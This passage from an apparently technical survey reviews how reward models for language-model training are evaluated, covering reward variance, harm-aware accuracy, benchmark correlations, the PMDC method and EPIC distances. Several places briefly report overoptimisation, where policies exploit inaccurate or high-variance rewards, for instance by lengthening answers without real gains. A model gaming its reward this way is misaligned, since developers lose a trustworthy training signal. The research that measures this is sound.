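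After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which was designed to be accurate but have low reward variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so those five alone can't show which one mattered.

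The table also shows that testing a reward model on outputs from outside the policy can be misleading. The model trained on no pairs from the policy had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback answers and the lowest on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues report that reward models trained without such pairs trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

A second experiment used four public reward models with several policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise accordingly.

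*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem with AI judges. An accurate 8-billion-parameter judge gave nearly constant rewards within each group of four sampled answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and trained the strongest policy. The researchers looked at only eight groups per judge, so this is more an illustration than a test.

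A well-calibrated reward can still be of limited use for training a policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against the correct answers for all 25,600 samples that a policy generated during training. The reward stayed well calibrated as the policy changed, and its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But it only partly improved the policy, because in some groups of answers neither this reward nor the one it was compared with gave a usable signal.

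### Errors that speed up training

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors do no harm and others help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 30 per cent and bad ones 69 per cent, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's score grows about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time and can keep doing so for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1 prevents this.

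They therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrong order if all the rejected answers have values below the policy's average, because such answers generally don't become more likely during training. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

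### Do benchmark scores predict results?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of best-of-N. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. For the best-of-N test, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. *ToolRM* (2025) ran a similar test for models that call software tools, with 11 reward models and 32 candidates.

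Other studies trained policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared the multilingual M-RewardBench with its own benchmark, CARE, using 17 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning, and compared ordinary accuracy with a score that also checks that reasoning.

| Study | Benchmark measure | Use of the reward | Correlation with results |
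|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| *ToolRM* | Tool-calling benchmark | Best-of-32 | 0.84 on average |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | M-RewardBench | Policy training | Below 0.32 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | CARE | Policy training | Above 0.77 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Policy training | 0.22 to 0.38 |
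| *R-Align* | Reasoning-checked score on one benchmark | Policy training | 0.95 |
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy and harm-aware variants | Policy training | Below 0.4 |

(The cultural awareness study reports squared correlations, which are converted to correlations here.) Both high figures for policy training come from researchers testing their own new measures, so others need to confirm them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also tests its own benchmark, and reports that it predicts both uses better than existing ones. Some of the low figures partly reflect a narrow range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. In *R-Align*, accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73 to 76 per cent.

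Malik and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO one. Policies did much worse if the reward model came from a different model family or version than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. In those cases, even top-scoring reward models often didn't improve the policy. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline from overoptimisation.

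On the UltraFeedback prompts, Melikidze and colleagues' reward models scored 56.8 with random pairs and 62.9 with pairs actively selected by DeltaUCB. Malik and colleagues found little difference between policies trained with reward models in this range, so DeltaUCB's lead may matter for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning.

Among the best reward models, those with higher benchmark scores can produce worse policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and results after policy training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that weaknesses of particular reward models mattered more than their scores. For example, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to lengthen the policy's answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

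Benchmark accuracy doesn't fully predict best-of-N performance either. In a study of image captions, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) retrained a reward model on checked outputs from the policy. The reward model got better at selecting captions, although its benchmark accuracy fell. The paper recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best sample from the policy it will be used with.

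### Testing where reward models disagree

Most pairs in a fixed benchmark say little about which of two good reward models is better, because both get them right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, spend labels only on pairs that separate the models. The method, PMDC, works as follows:

1. Collect answers to many unlabelled prompts from a range of language models.
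2. Have every reward model score all the answers, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each two reward models, find the pairs of answers with the largest |gap under one model − gap under the other|.
4. Have a judge pick the better answer in each of these pairs.
5. Give a reward model a win if it agrees with the judge and its rival doesn't.
6. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to rank the reward models.

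Luo and colleagues tested ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five answers each. They used ten pairs of answers for each of the 45 match-ups between models, which needed 450 labels. Labelling every pair of answers to the same prompt would have needed 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the pairs, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5 per cent of the time. The models' rankings changed little over five runs with different prompts and answers, and much less than when the pairs were chosen at random.

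The ranking differs greatly from that of RewardBench 2. Seven of the ten models also appear in Malik and colleagues' list of top models:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | PMDC rank | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 10 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 7 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 2 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 1 | 91.6% |
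| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 9 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 4 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 6 | 44.1% |

The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.32. The top model on RewardBench 2 came last in PMDC. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well some models handle new material.

The agreement rates don't measure accuracy in ordinary use. Across all ten models they average 50 per cent, as they would if the two models being compared disagreed on every chosen pair. The rescaling in step 2 may also affect the ranking. If most of a model's scores lie between 0 and 10 but one is −90, rescaling shrinks an ordinary gap of 5 to 0.05. The method then mostly chooses pairs to which the other model gives widely different scores, and that model probably ranks many of those pairs correctly.

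The study trained no policies, so it doesn't show which ranking is the better guide to training. It used 4,500 of the contested pairs to fine-tune a reward model. The paper reports that the model's RewardBench 2 score rose by 3.1 points, but the six category scores it lists imply a rise of only 1.2. The method also needs many more labels as the number of models grows. Comparing the 113 models that Malik and colleagues tested would take 6,328 match-ups and about 63,000 labels.

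### Distances between reward functions

When a true reward function is available, as in a simulation, a researcher can compare it directly with a learned one. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this without training a policy. It first removes differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as bonuses for reaching a state that later costs cancel out. It then computes

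distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2),

which is 0 if the two rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exact opposites. If only the immediate reward counts, as when a chatbot gets one reward for a whole answer, the first step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average value.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, explain that EPIC needs rewards for most possible transitions, which are combinations of a state, an action and the next state. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 transitions if every square can lead to every other, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. The missing transitions distort the averages that EPIC subtracts. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds averaging terms to suit the transitions in the data. In tests ranging from grids to the video game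 StarCraft II, it was better than earlier distances for identifying rewards that came from the same agent.

Both distances need a reference reward, which chatbots lack. A developer can still measure the distance between two reward models, but two models with the same fault may be very close. A distance of zero also doesn't guarantee that two reward models will train a policy equally fast. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so Model 1 in the earlier example is at distance zero from a copy with all its values multiplied by 40, although the copy has 1,600 times the reward variance.
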